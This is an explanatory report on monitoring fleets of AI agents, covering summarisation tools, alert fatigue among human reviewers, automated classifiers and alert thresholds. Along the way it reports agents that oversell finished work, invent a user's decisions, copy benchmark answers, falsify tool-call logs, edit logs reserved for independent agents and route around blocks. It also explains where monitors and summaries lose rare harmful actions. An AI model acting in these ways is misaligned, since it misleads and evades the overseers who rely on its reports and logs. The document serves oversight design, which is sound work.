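Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use its models without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then groups conversations whose embeddings are close together.
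3. A language model reads a sample of conversations from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and description.
4. Software merges the clusters into broader categories, until a few dozen categories cover thousands of clusters.
5. An analyst browses the result on a map, starting with the broad categories and zooming in.

An organisation can apply the same steps to agents' sessions. They are also cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

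In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The 94% mostly reflects common topics. If one conversation in 10,000 involved something dangerous, the test would contain about two such conversations, and misplacing both would lower the accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Clio has found abuse that no single conversation revealed. In one large cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together. However, Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

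### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic uses a second method, hierarchical summarisation, to look more closely at individual users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked after Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer.

A language model first condenses each interaction (a prompt and Claude's response) to a few hundred tokens, which are words or parts of words. The original can run to hundreds of thousands. The short version records what the user intended and any real-world results. The model then reads hundreds of these short versions together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report sorts possible harms into tiers, which determine what people review, and cites interactions that a reviewer can open.

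The second level can reveal harm that depends on repetition. One click on a website could be a routine test, but thousands could be part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. The method also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not listed. In a separate test of monitors, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that hierarchical summarisation helped two Claude models recognise harmful computer use, and helped the newer one more.

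Anthropic's staff compared a sample of summaries with the original interactions. They judged that 96% of the summaries were accurate enough to assess harm and 98% were complete enough. These are good results, but at the same completeness, a fleet running 25,000 sessions a day would still produce about 500 summaries a day with major gaps.

The two percentages also cover only the first level. To check the second level, reviewers read each user's report. If it suggested a violation, they opened the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable. This check can expose false alarms, but it provides little evidence about harm missing from a reassuring report, because reviewers had no reason to open the interactions it summarised.

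### Comparing one group of agents with another

Newer tools use summaries to decide which original records a person should read. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) is based on the idea that misbehaviour is often more common in one group of agents than in others. The tool summarises each action in two lines, one on what the agent did and one on why, and leaves out project-specific details. It then places similar actions close together on a map and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the rest.

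The tool revealed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite deleted code. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50% to 18.8%. An ordinary monitor could easily have missed the copying. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it classified the action as routine until they gave it a description of the problem.

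In three tests, reviewers who followed the tool's suggested order would have reached a confirmed case within about four actions on average. In random order, they would have needed 6 to 91. But in the hardest test, misbehaviour made up 1.1% of actions, about a thousand times the share of dangerous actions on Day A. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster.

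### Where a rare case disappears

Suppose an agent deletes a table of customer records, and the software clusters this action with 999 harmless database commands. The deletion can drop out of the summary in several ways.

A language model may never read the deletion if it is given only a sample of the commands. *HERCULES* (2025), another clustering tool, writes each cluster's title and one- or two-sentence description from a sample of the items. At higher levels, it can also use a sample of the descriptions from the level below. If the model reads 20 of the 1,000 commands, there is a 2% chance that the deletion is among them.

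If the deletion is unusual enough to form its own small cluster, a privacy rule like the one in Anthropic's study of tool calls may remove it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines Clio's privacy protections, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a cluster too small to keep. Anthropic does not apply its minimum cluster sizes when it uses Clio for safety investigations, and an organisation investigating its own agents can make the same exception.

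A model may also leave out a rare failure because of its instructions. Transluce's *Docent Agent* investigates collections of agent runs and writes reports on them. One of its example prompts asks for "prevalent" failures. This is sensible for a developer deciding what to fix next, but a model that follows the prompt correctly will leave out a failure that happened once. Overseers who want to know about single severe cases have to ask for them separately.

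A model that reads the deletion and has no instruction to ignore it may still omit it, because every level of summary has to leave something out. If each of three levels has an 80% chance of keeping the deletion, the chance that it reaches the top is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

| Chance that each level keeps the case | After one level | After two levels | After three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
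| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

If the model also had only a 2% chance of reading the deletion, the chance that the deletion reaches the top would fall from 51% to about 1%.

The calculation assumes that each level keeps the case with the same probability, whatever happened at earlier levels. In practice, the probability depends on the wording of the first summary. The next level is much more likely to mention the deletion if the first summary describes it as an irreversible loss of customer records than if it says "removed old data".

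### How much summaries leave out

Some of the best evidence on omissions comes from hospitals, where language models now summarise patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions but only 5 invented statements in 147 summaries. In the paper's own test, two doctors reviewed possible omissions from summaries of 25 hospital stays. The summaries left out an average of 5.6 clinically important facts, counting those that at least one doctor confirmed. The true number may be higher, because the average covers only the ten most likely omissions that the paper's method found in each summary.

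Software logs are closer to the records of a fleet of AI agents. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested 14 language models on summarising 90 simulated system failures from logs averaging 56,000 lines each. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.73 out of 1, just below the 0.75 that indicates a good match with the reference summary. At its medium setting, it took about seven minutes and cost $1.56 per failure.

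The best models were nearly perfect at the overall diagnosis but weaker at supporting it with evidence from the log. GPT-5.4's main problem in its weakest cases was omitting or misreading critical evidence. Newer models may do better, but the test was in one respect easier than summarising a fleet's logs. Every test log contained a failure, and the prompt asked for an account of it, whereas most of a fleet's sessions contain nothing wrong.

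Summaries also tend to represent common points better than unusual ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 language models summarised public opinions, including sets of 1,000 opinions about tariffs and about AI. Another model, which the researchers had trained on people's ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Unusual opinions scored an average of 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. The scores of randomly chosen groups differed by at most 0.002, so group size does not explain the gap.

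These gaps are small, but the unusual opinions made up about a tenth of the total, and dangerous actions are far rarer than that in most fleets. None of these tests involved one dangerous action hidden among a million harmless ones, so the 80% in the calculation above is only an illustration.

### What agents report about their own work

Many agents finish a session with a report to the user. The report is much shorter than the log, but it is a separate source with its own bias, so summarising it is not the same as summarising the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. The sessions averaged about 61 tool calls, and the reports referred to about one action in eleven. Someone who read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

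A report is meant to leave some things out. It is more worrying that these figures were no better in sessions where a person later had to correct the agent. The further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

Agents also make false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. The collection cannot show how often this happens, because it contains only claims that a user challenged.

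In August 2026, researchers published an estimate of overselling based on 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from their own use of coding agents. They defined overselling as claims that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the log supported.

A language-model judge, Claude Opus 5, followed a written procedure. It listed the agent's claims, searched the log for evidence on each one, and checked whether that evidence was missing or contradicted the claim. It then excluded claims that the agent had properly qualified. A case counted as severe if the overselling was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live.

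For each case that the judge had marked as severe, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then wrote the strongest argument that no overselling had occurred and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed disagreements between the two models and revised the judge's instructions.

They found severe overselling in 1.8% of the public sessions. In one example of a severe case from the judge's instructions, an agent had to ask a user about a product's design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. At a rate of 1.8%, a fleet with 25,000 sessions a day would produce 450 severe cases daily.

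The true rate of severe cases may be higher than 1.8%, because the verifier could remove false alarms but could not find severe cases that the judge had missed. The judge also had instructions to mark a case as severe only if the log contained strong evidence. The researchers found misleading omissions especially difficult to detect, because detecting them required checking the entire log.

The sample limits what an organisation can conclude about its own agents. Different models worked on different, non-random sets of tasks, so the results cannot show which model oversells most. A few users can also have a large effect on the results. Severe cases of agents weakening or avoiding reviews appeared in 1.9% of the public sessions, but almost half came from one user, possibly because that user had set unusually explicit review rules.

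### Keeping rare cases in the report

An organisation can send the highest-scoring actions directly to the top, unsummarised, alongside the written summary. Suppose this list includes 70% of dangerous actions, and a three-level summary keeps 51% of the rest. About 85% of dangerous actions would then reach the top. The real figure would probably be lower, because language models often make the same mistakes.

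Simple software can search every log without sampling or compression. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends counting basic features, such as the length of a session, and searching for particular words or error messages. A risk owner could use such a search to list every command that deletes a table. But these searches find only the wording that someone thought to look for, and Tamkin and colleagues report that they would have missed several of the abuses Clio found.

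Readers can check a claim if it links to its log entry. Every level of summary has to keep these links, which does not happen automatically. Transluce warns that each step of its tool can cite only the items it receives directly, not those that earlier steps cited, so a final report might link to another summary instead of the original action.

Access to the original text also helps the model that writes the summary. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) explains that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify invented details. In its tests on legal and narrative texts, Llama 3.1 models wrote better summaries when they also had relevant passages from the source.

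Readers can't find omissions by following a summary's links, because an omitted event has no claim to check. To find omissions, software has to start from the log. Lin and colleagues trained a model on doctors' past summaries to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include. Their system takes the 100 sentences ranked most important and has a language model check whether the new summary covers them, at a cost of $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. When doctors reviewed the same number of possible omissions from each system, they confirmed 5.6 per summary from this one, compared with 3.3 from one that used a language model to judge importance. An organisation could train a similar system on its past incident reports, but that system might overlook a new kind of failure.

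Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test one chosen fact at a time. They replace the fact in the source, keep the summary unchanged, and measure how much this changes the probability a language model assigns to the summary. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably does not depend on that fact. They tried this on only 80 pairs of summaries and warn that the result is not the probability that the summary covers the fact. Someone has to choose the facts, so the test best suits a short list of high-scoring actions.

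Planting known cases in the source material directly measures how much a summary leaves out. *Summary of a Haystack* (2024) placed chosen facts in collections of documents, then scored how many of them each summary covered and whether it cited the right documents. Even systems that were told which documents were relevant scored at least ten points below the estimated human score of 56%. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but each planted fact appeared in several documents, which made it easier to notice than a single dangerous action.

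For a fleet, the planted cases should be as isolated as real ones. If staff put 100 similar deletions into one day's logs, the deletions could form a cluster and reach the top level as a common theme. A better test plants one case in each of 100 separate runs of the summary and varies the kind of harm. If 51 of them reach the top level, the true survival rate is probably between 41% and 61%. Staff can also count how many remain after each level to see where the summary loses them.

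The same technique can test automated checkers. Iakovlev and colleagues put deliberate errors into material for their benchmark, and the language models checking it caught 98% of the errors.

All of these remedies depend on accurate logs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that during the Hugging Face incident, agents learned to falsify their tool calls, so the recorded commands and outputs no longer matched what they had done. Some agents in the 8,600 coding sessions also wrote entries in logs that only independent agents were supposed to edit.

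*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, distinguishes between recording inside the agent's software and recording at a boundary, such as the point where a request reaches a tool or another system. Recording inside the software can capture the agent's plans and reasoning. Recording at a boundary captures less of this, but the record is harder for an agent to falsify if the agent has no permission to edit it. An organisation that keeps both kinds of record can compare them, for example by checking every payment an agent reports against the payment system's records.

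## How many alerts can people review before they stop noticing the real ones?

People still have to review the cases that the monitor flags, however good the logs and summaries are. The length of their queue depends mostly on harmless actions, because there are so many of them. Suppose a fleet of agents takes a million actions in a day, 100 of which are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are real. At five minutes each, the alerts take about 91 hours to review. If a person can review carefully for six hours a day, the organisation needs about 15 reviewers.

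The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and f is the false alarm rate.

| Harmful actions in a million | False alarm rate | Alerts | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,090 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% | 91 hours |
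| 100 | 0.01% | 190 | 47% | 16 hours |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 84 hours |

A monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would add only ten alerts to the queue, while a tenfold cut in the false alarm rate would save reviewers 75 hours. If the agents become ten times safer (last row), the queue hardly shrinks, but reviewers open more than 100 false alarms for each real one. These figures are for single actions. False alarms add up over a session, so a team that reviews whole sessions has to count flagged sessions instead.

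An alert budget is the number of alerts that the available reviewers can examine properly. Two people who each review for six hours a day, at five minutes per alert, have a daily budget of 144. If they open the 1,090 alerts in random order, they will reach about 12 of the 90 real ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* calls the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision the "uninvestigated rate", which would be 87% here.

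This arithmetic assumes that reviewers recognise every real alert they open. The evidence suggests that they often don't.

### Approving agents' commands

The most direct evidence about agents comes from Claude Code, which used to require users' permission by default before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because if one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests.

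To test whether people notice dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Anthropic's automated classifier, the basis of a setting called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

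Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like alert fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50.

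Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The test was also artificial, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. Someone whose whole job is to examine alerts should do better than a developer trying to finish a task. So although the 13.6% figure is a strong warning about permission requests, it is a poor estimate of how a dedicated review team would perform.

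Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users may have given their agents different work.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and one decision covers many actions. But users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate isn't evidence that they would spot a dangerous one.

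Some approvals fail for reasons other than fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so even a well-rested reviewer who sees only the command can't judge it.

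People who turn off approval requests may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have replaced constant approval with occasional supervision.

### Alarms in hospitals and security teams

Hospitals have had too many alarms for decades. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

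Trained nurses checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. The false alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, which is usually fatal without treatment, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most sensors, produced 45% of the alarms.

Even correct alarms often required no action. Of 168 real alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds that would warrant treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. These counts exclude one patient whose implanted device ended each episode.

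Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not study how staff responded, so their study shows the conditions for alert fatigue without measuring it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found that 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerting reported mainly negative effects, including staff ignoring or switching off alarms. Staff complaints are an unreliable measure of alert fatigue, though. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, some clinicians reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

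Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, do work closer to monitoring agents. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. At five minutes per alert, reviewing a day's alerts would take about 820 people working eight hours each.

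For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The interviews showed that most "false positives" were what analysts call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected something, such as an outdated program, but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. A more accurate detector would still raise these alerts because it would lack the necessary information about the business.

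The samples were small, and managers helped recruit the participants. Alahmadi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which security staff did not consider false positives a major problem. Still, ignoring a real alert can be very expensive. Before thieves stole customers' card details from the retailer Target in 2013, a new detection tool found the malware, and one security team passed the alarm to another, which took no action.

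Analysts can often judge an alarm correctly when someone asks them to. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees judged real alarms from their own security centre. They were correct in 83% of cases, although they rarely gave a correct justification. If reviewers were 83% accurate on both real and false alerts, they would dismiss 15 of the 90 real alerts in our example and pass on about 170 false ones.

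### Volume, repetition or workload?

"Alert fatigue" can refer to several problems, each of which calls for a different remedy. People may get too many alerts, see the same alert too often, have too much other work, or come to expect that any given alert is false.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate some of these explanations. They analysed more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. These went to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners over three and a half years.

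| Possible cause | How they measured it | Result for reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Too many alerts at once | Average reminders per patient visit | Acceptance 30% lower for each extra reminder |
| Repetition | Share of reminders repeated for the same patient within a year | Acceptance 10% lower for each extra five percentage points |
| Heavy workload | Patients and visits per year | No clear effect |
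| Growing used to a new alert | Acceptance of six new reminders over time | No consistent decline |

These results suggest that the number and repetition of alerts matter more than general workload. However, the study compared clinicians with one another, so those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug warnings also accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by overload alone. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a difference between the clinicians' patients explains this.

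A clinician who has already considered a reminder has good reason to dismiss it the next time, so not every dismissal is a mistake. Clinicians dismissed 88% of a reminder's repeats if they had dismissed it the first time, and 52% if they had accepted it. The study did not measure how many dismissals were wrong.

Other research is mixed. According to Ancker and colleagues, an influential review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed. But a randomised trial of public health messages found that each extra message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. Some evidence also suggests that people get used to an alert. In one study, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

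Anthropic's experiment can't show why testers became less careful. By the time they had seen 50 requests, they had also seen 50 harmless ones in a row, spent longer at work and repeated the same click many times. Any of these could have been the cause.

### Rare cases are easier to miss

Experiments give much stronger support to the idea that people miss real cases because they rarely see any. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for dangerous objects in simulated X-rays of baggage. The share of these objects that people missed was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did.

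Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), they mixed 100 breast scans, half of which showed cancer, into a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months, so that only about 1% of the scans the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

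The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the share of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings. But the missed cancers could be seen. Of the 15 missed in normal work, all six radiologists found the same seven in the laboratory, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from other items (sensitivity) hardly changed, but people needed much more evidence before reporting a target (the criterion). Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be an overestimate.

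Telling people after every decision whether they were right made the shift larger. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, the opposite can happen in some tasks. As clear cases become rarer, people who sort ambiguous items one at a time may start to count milder ones as targets. A review team that never learns how its cases turned out could therefore start to flag either fewer cases or more.

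In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and concluded that they missed rare targets mainly because their minds had drifted from the task. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of target rarity, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

In nearly all of this research, people look at images. Reviewers who read commands and logs may behave differently, although they face a similar decision about how much evidence justifies stopping an agent. In our example, 8% of alerts are real, which is close to the 2% to 5% in most of the experiments. Very little research applies to unflagged actions, of which one in 100,000 is harmful.

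Reviewers may miss a rare kind of harm even if real alerts are common overall. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, reviewers who see permission errors every day could miss the year's only attempt to copy a customer database.

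### Fewer alerts in a better order

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical automated guards for one coding agent. One sends five actions a day to a human reviewer, and the other sends 500. The second guard's routine cases use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones, although most people would think that guard is safer.

The easiest alerts to remove are those that nobody would act on even if they were true. In the hospital data, one harmless heart rhythm produced 4,361 audible alarms, about a third of all those the nurses checked. The rhythm never needed treatment, and none of its alarms coincided with a cardiac or respiratory arrest, so switching off the sound would have lost nothing in that sample. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists dismissed 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones, and still dismissed 86% afterwards.

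Grouping repeated alerts is also promising. If one misconfigured script causes 600 of the 1,090 alerts, a reviewer could see one entry for the script and 490 others. A harmful action might look like the rest of its group, so the entry should show the number of alerts, their highest score and any action with a different target or tool. The reviewer can then dismiss the alerts the script caused without automatically dismissing others that resemble them.

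Ranking matters when there are more alerts than reviewers have time to check. Uetz and colleagues recommend that security analysts start with the highest-scoring alerts and work down until their time runs out, because a fixed threshold usually produces too many alerts or too few. If ranking put half of the 90 real alerts among the first 144, our two reviewers would reach 45 of them instead of 12. This works only if the top scores vary enough, and it assumes that each case takes the same time, which Uetz and colleagues acknowledge may be an oversimplification.

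Limiting alerts per reviewer protects attention, but little evidence supports any particular limit. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a survey in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance, and a medical alert differs from a five-minute investigation. According to the review, researchers have also tried ranking alerts in tiers, requiring a reason for dismissing severe ones, and using machine learning to suppress others, but only in single-site studies.

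An organisation can look for its reviewers' limit by spreading known harmful cases through the queue and recording what share they catch at different points in the day. If they catch 80% in the first two hours and 50% in the last two, shortening shifts may help more than adding another monitor.

### Planted cases

Many countries already require airports to use a system that plants an image of a weapon or explosive in the X-ray of a real bag, then immediately tells the screener that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, investigated whether such tests also help people find real targets.

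In one experiment, 32 people searched for two shapes, each appearing in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 planted targets and pointed each one out after the person had answered, the share of ordinary targets that people found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms did not rise significantly. In another experiment, some participants saw planted targets of only one shape. They became better at finding that shape but not the other.

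Planted cases may therefore direct attention towards known kinds of harm without helping reviewers notice new ones. They also take up review time, and in the eye-tracking experiment they made up a quarter of all trials. If a team with an unranked backlog spent a quarter of its review time on planted cases, and this raised the share of real cases it noticed among those it opened from 68.0% to 75.6%, it would still find fewer real cases overall. With a ranked queue, the loss would be smaller because the team would drop its least suspicious alerts.

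Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including working in pairs and forcing slower answers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

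There is a stronger case for using planted cases to measure how well reviewers perform, which also requires far fewer of them. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method to audit radiologists' work. If an organisation plants 40 harmful actions among its alerts over two weeks and reviewers catch 28, their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 82%. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and reviewers catch 70% of those, only about 63% of harmful actions would lead to a response.

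### Automated first review

A second automated check can remove many false alarms before they reach a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one with two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and has instructions to block an action when in doubt. The second reasons through only the actions that the first would block.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Harmful actions missed |
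|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If these rates applied to our fleet and every blocked action went to a reviewer, the first stage alone would create about 85,000 alerts and more than 7,000 hours of work. Using both stages would reduce this to about 4,080 alerts and 340 hours, but the system would miss about ten more of the 100 harmful actions. The test included only 52 harmful actions, so the true share missed could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

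In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An organisation can therefore send irreversible actions to a person for review when the agent has only a vague instruction.

Auto mode also keeps most blocked actions out of the review queue by returning them to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way to do the task. It asks the user for help after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. A false alarm usually leads to another attempt by the agent instead of taking five minutes of a person's time. This makes a cautious classifier much more practical, though the organisation still has to watch for agents that respond to a block by finding a way around it.

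Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is sensible if there are few such changes and the reviewer has enough context to judge them. Sending the same person every action as an extra safeguard would again produce so many alerts that they stop noticing the real ones.

### How a higher threshold can remove the tail

The quickest way to shorten a queue is to raise the score at which the monitor sends an alert. This can make every measure of the queue look better while hiding the most harmful cases from reviewers.

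Suppose 90 of the 100 harmful actions are routine slips that cost $1,000 each, and the other ten are payments of $1 million to the wrong account. The slips have familiar patterns and score highly. The payments look almost the same as legitimate ones, so they score lower.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Slips flagged, out of 90 | 81 | 78 |
| Wrong payments flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 2 |
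| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 44% |
| Review time | 91 hours | 15 hours |
| Possible losses among flagged actions | $9.1 million | $2.1 million |

A risk owner who saw only the review time and the share of real alerts would prefer the higher threshold. Reviewers might even stop more harmful actions with it. As an illustration, suppose they stop 5% of the harmful actions in the long queue and 17% in the short one, the rates from Anthropic's experiment. With the higher threshold, they would stop about 14 harmful actions instead of 5, but the losses they prevented would fall from about $454,000 to $353,000.

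The organisation can keep the lower threshold for large payments and use the higher one for other actions. If the fleet makes 2,000 large payments a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% adds about two false alarms. The queue grows from 180 alerts to about 189 and again contains nine of the ten wrong payments.

A calculation can help set the threshold for each type of action. A review is worthwhile if the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss and by the chance that the reviewer stops it, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. For a $1 million payment with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the expected loss is $100, so a review is worth $50 if reviewers stop half of the wrong payments. An alert costs somewhat more than five minutes' pay, because it also uses attention that reviewers need for other alerts.

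Excluding particular alerts can gradually hide the rare real ones. A team that sees repeated false alarms from one program may tell the monitor to ignore that program. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of security detection rules. Giving each exclusion an owner and an expiry date would force someone to reconsider it, for example after the organisation has given the program access to payments.

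### Sampling actions that nobody flagged

To find out what a higher alert threshold has removed, people have to examine some of the actions the monitor did not flag, because they can't learn this by counting alerts.

A small random sample from the whole fleet can reveal a large failure. Suppose a model update causes the monitor to miss a mistake that affects 1% of actions. A team that checks 20 unflagged actions a day has a 95% chance of reviewing at least one of these mistakes within 15 days. But the same sample is far too small to measure rare misses, such as the eight wrong payments and 12 slips that get past the higher threshold each day.

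Sampling from actions that could cause large losses works much better than sampling from all actions. If the team checks 20 of the roughly 2,000 unflagged payments each day, it should find about five wrong ones in 60 days. Finding five would imply that about eight wrong payments go unflagged each day, with a 95% range of roughly three to 19. Even three a day would justify changing the threshold. The organisation still needs the small sample from all actions, because its list of dangerous action types may be incomplete.

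The rare-target problem is extreme for the reviewers of these samples, because almost everything they open is harmless. If they know a case is from the unflagged sample, they may expect to find nothing. The organisation can therefore mix these cases with ordinary alerts and hide the monitor's scores. It can also plant harmful cases to estimate how many harmful actions the reviewers miss. If they recognise 70% of planted wrong payments, the estimate of wrong payments missed each day rises from eight to about 12.

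All of this has to fit within the alert budget. With 144 cases a day, the two reviewers could review the 100 highest-ranked alerts, 20 unflagged payments, 20 other unflagged actions and four planted cases. They would open 44 fewer alerts than if they worked only through the queue, but they would learn what the monitor misses.

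## How does the design of a dashboard change what executives act on?

Executives usually see a fleet of AI agents only through a page or screen that someone else designed. No published experiment seems to have tested how executives respond to a dashboard for such agents, so the evidence must come from elsewhere.

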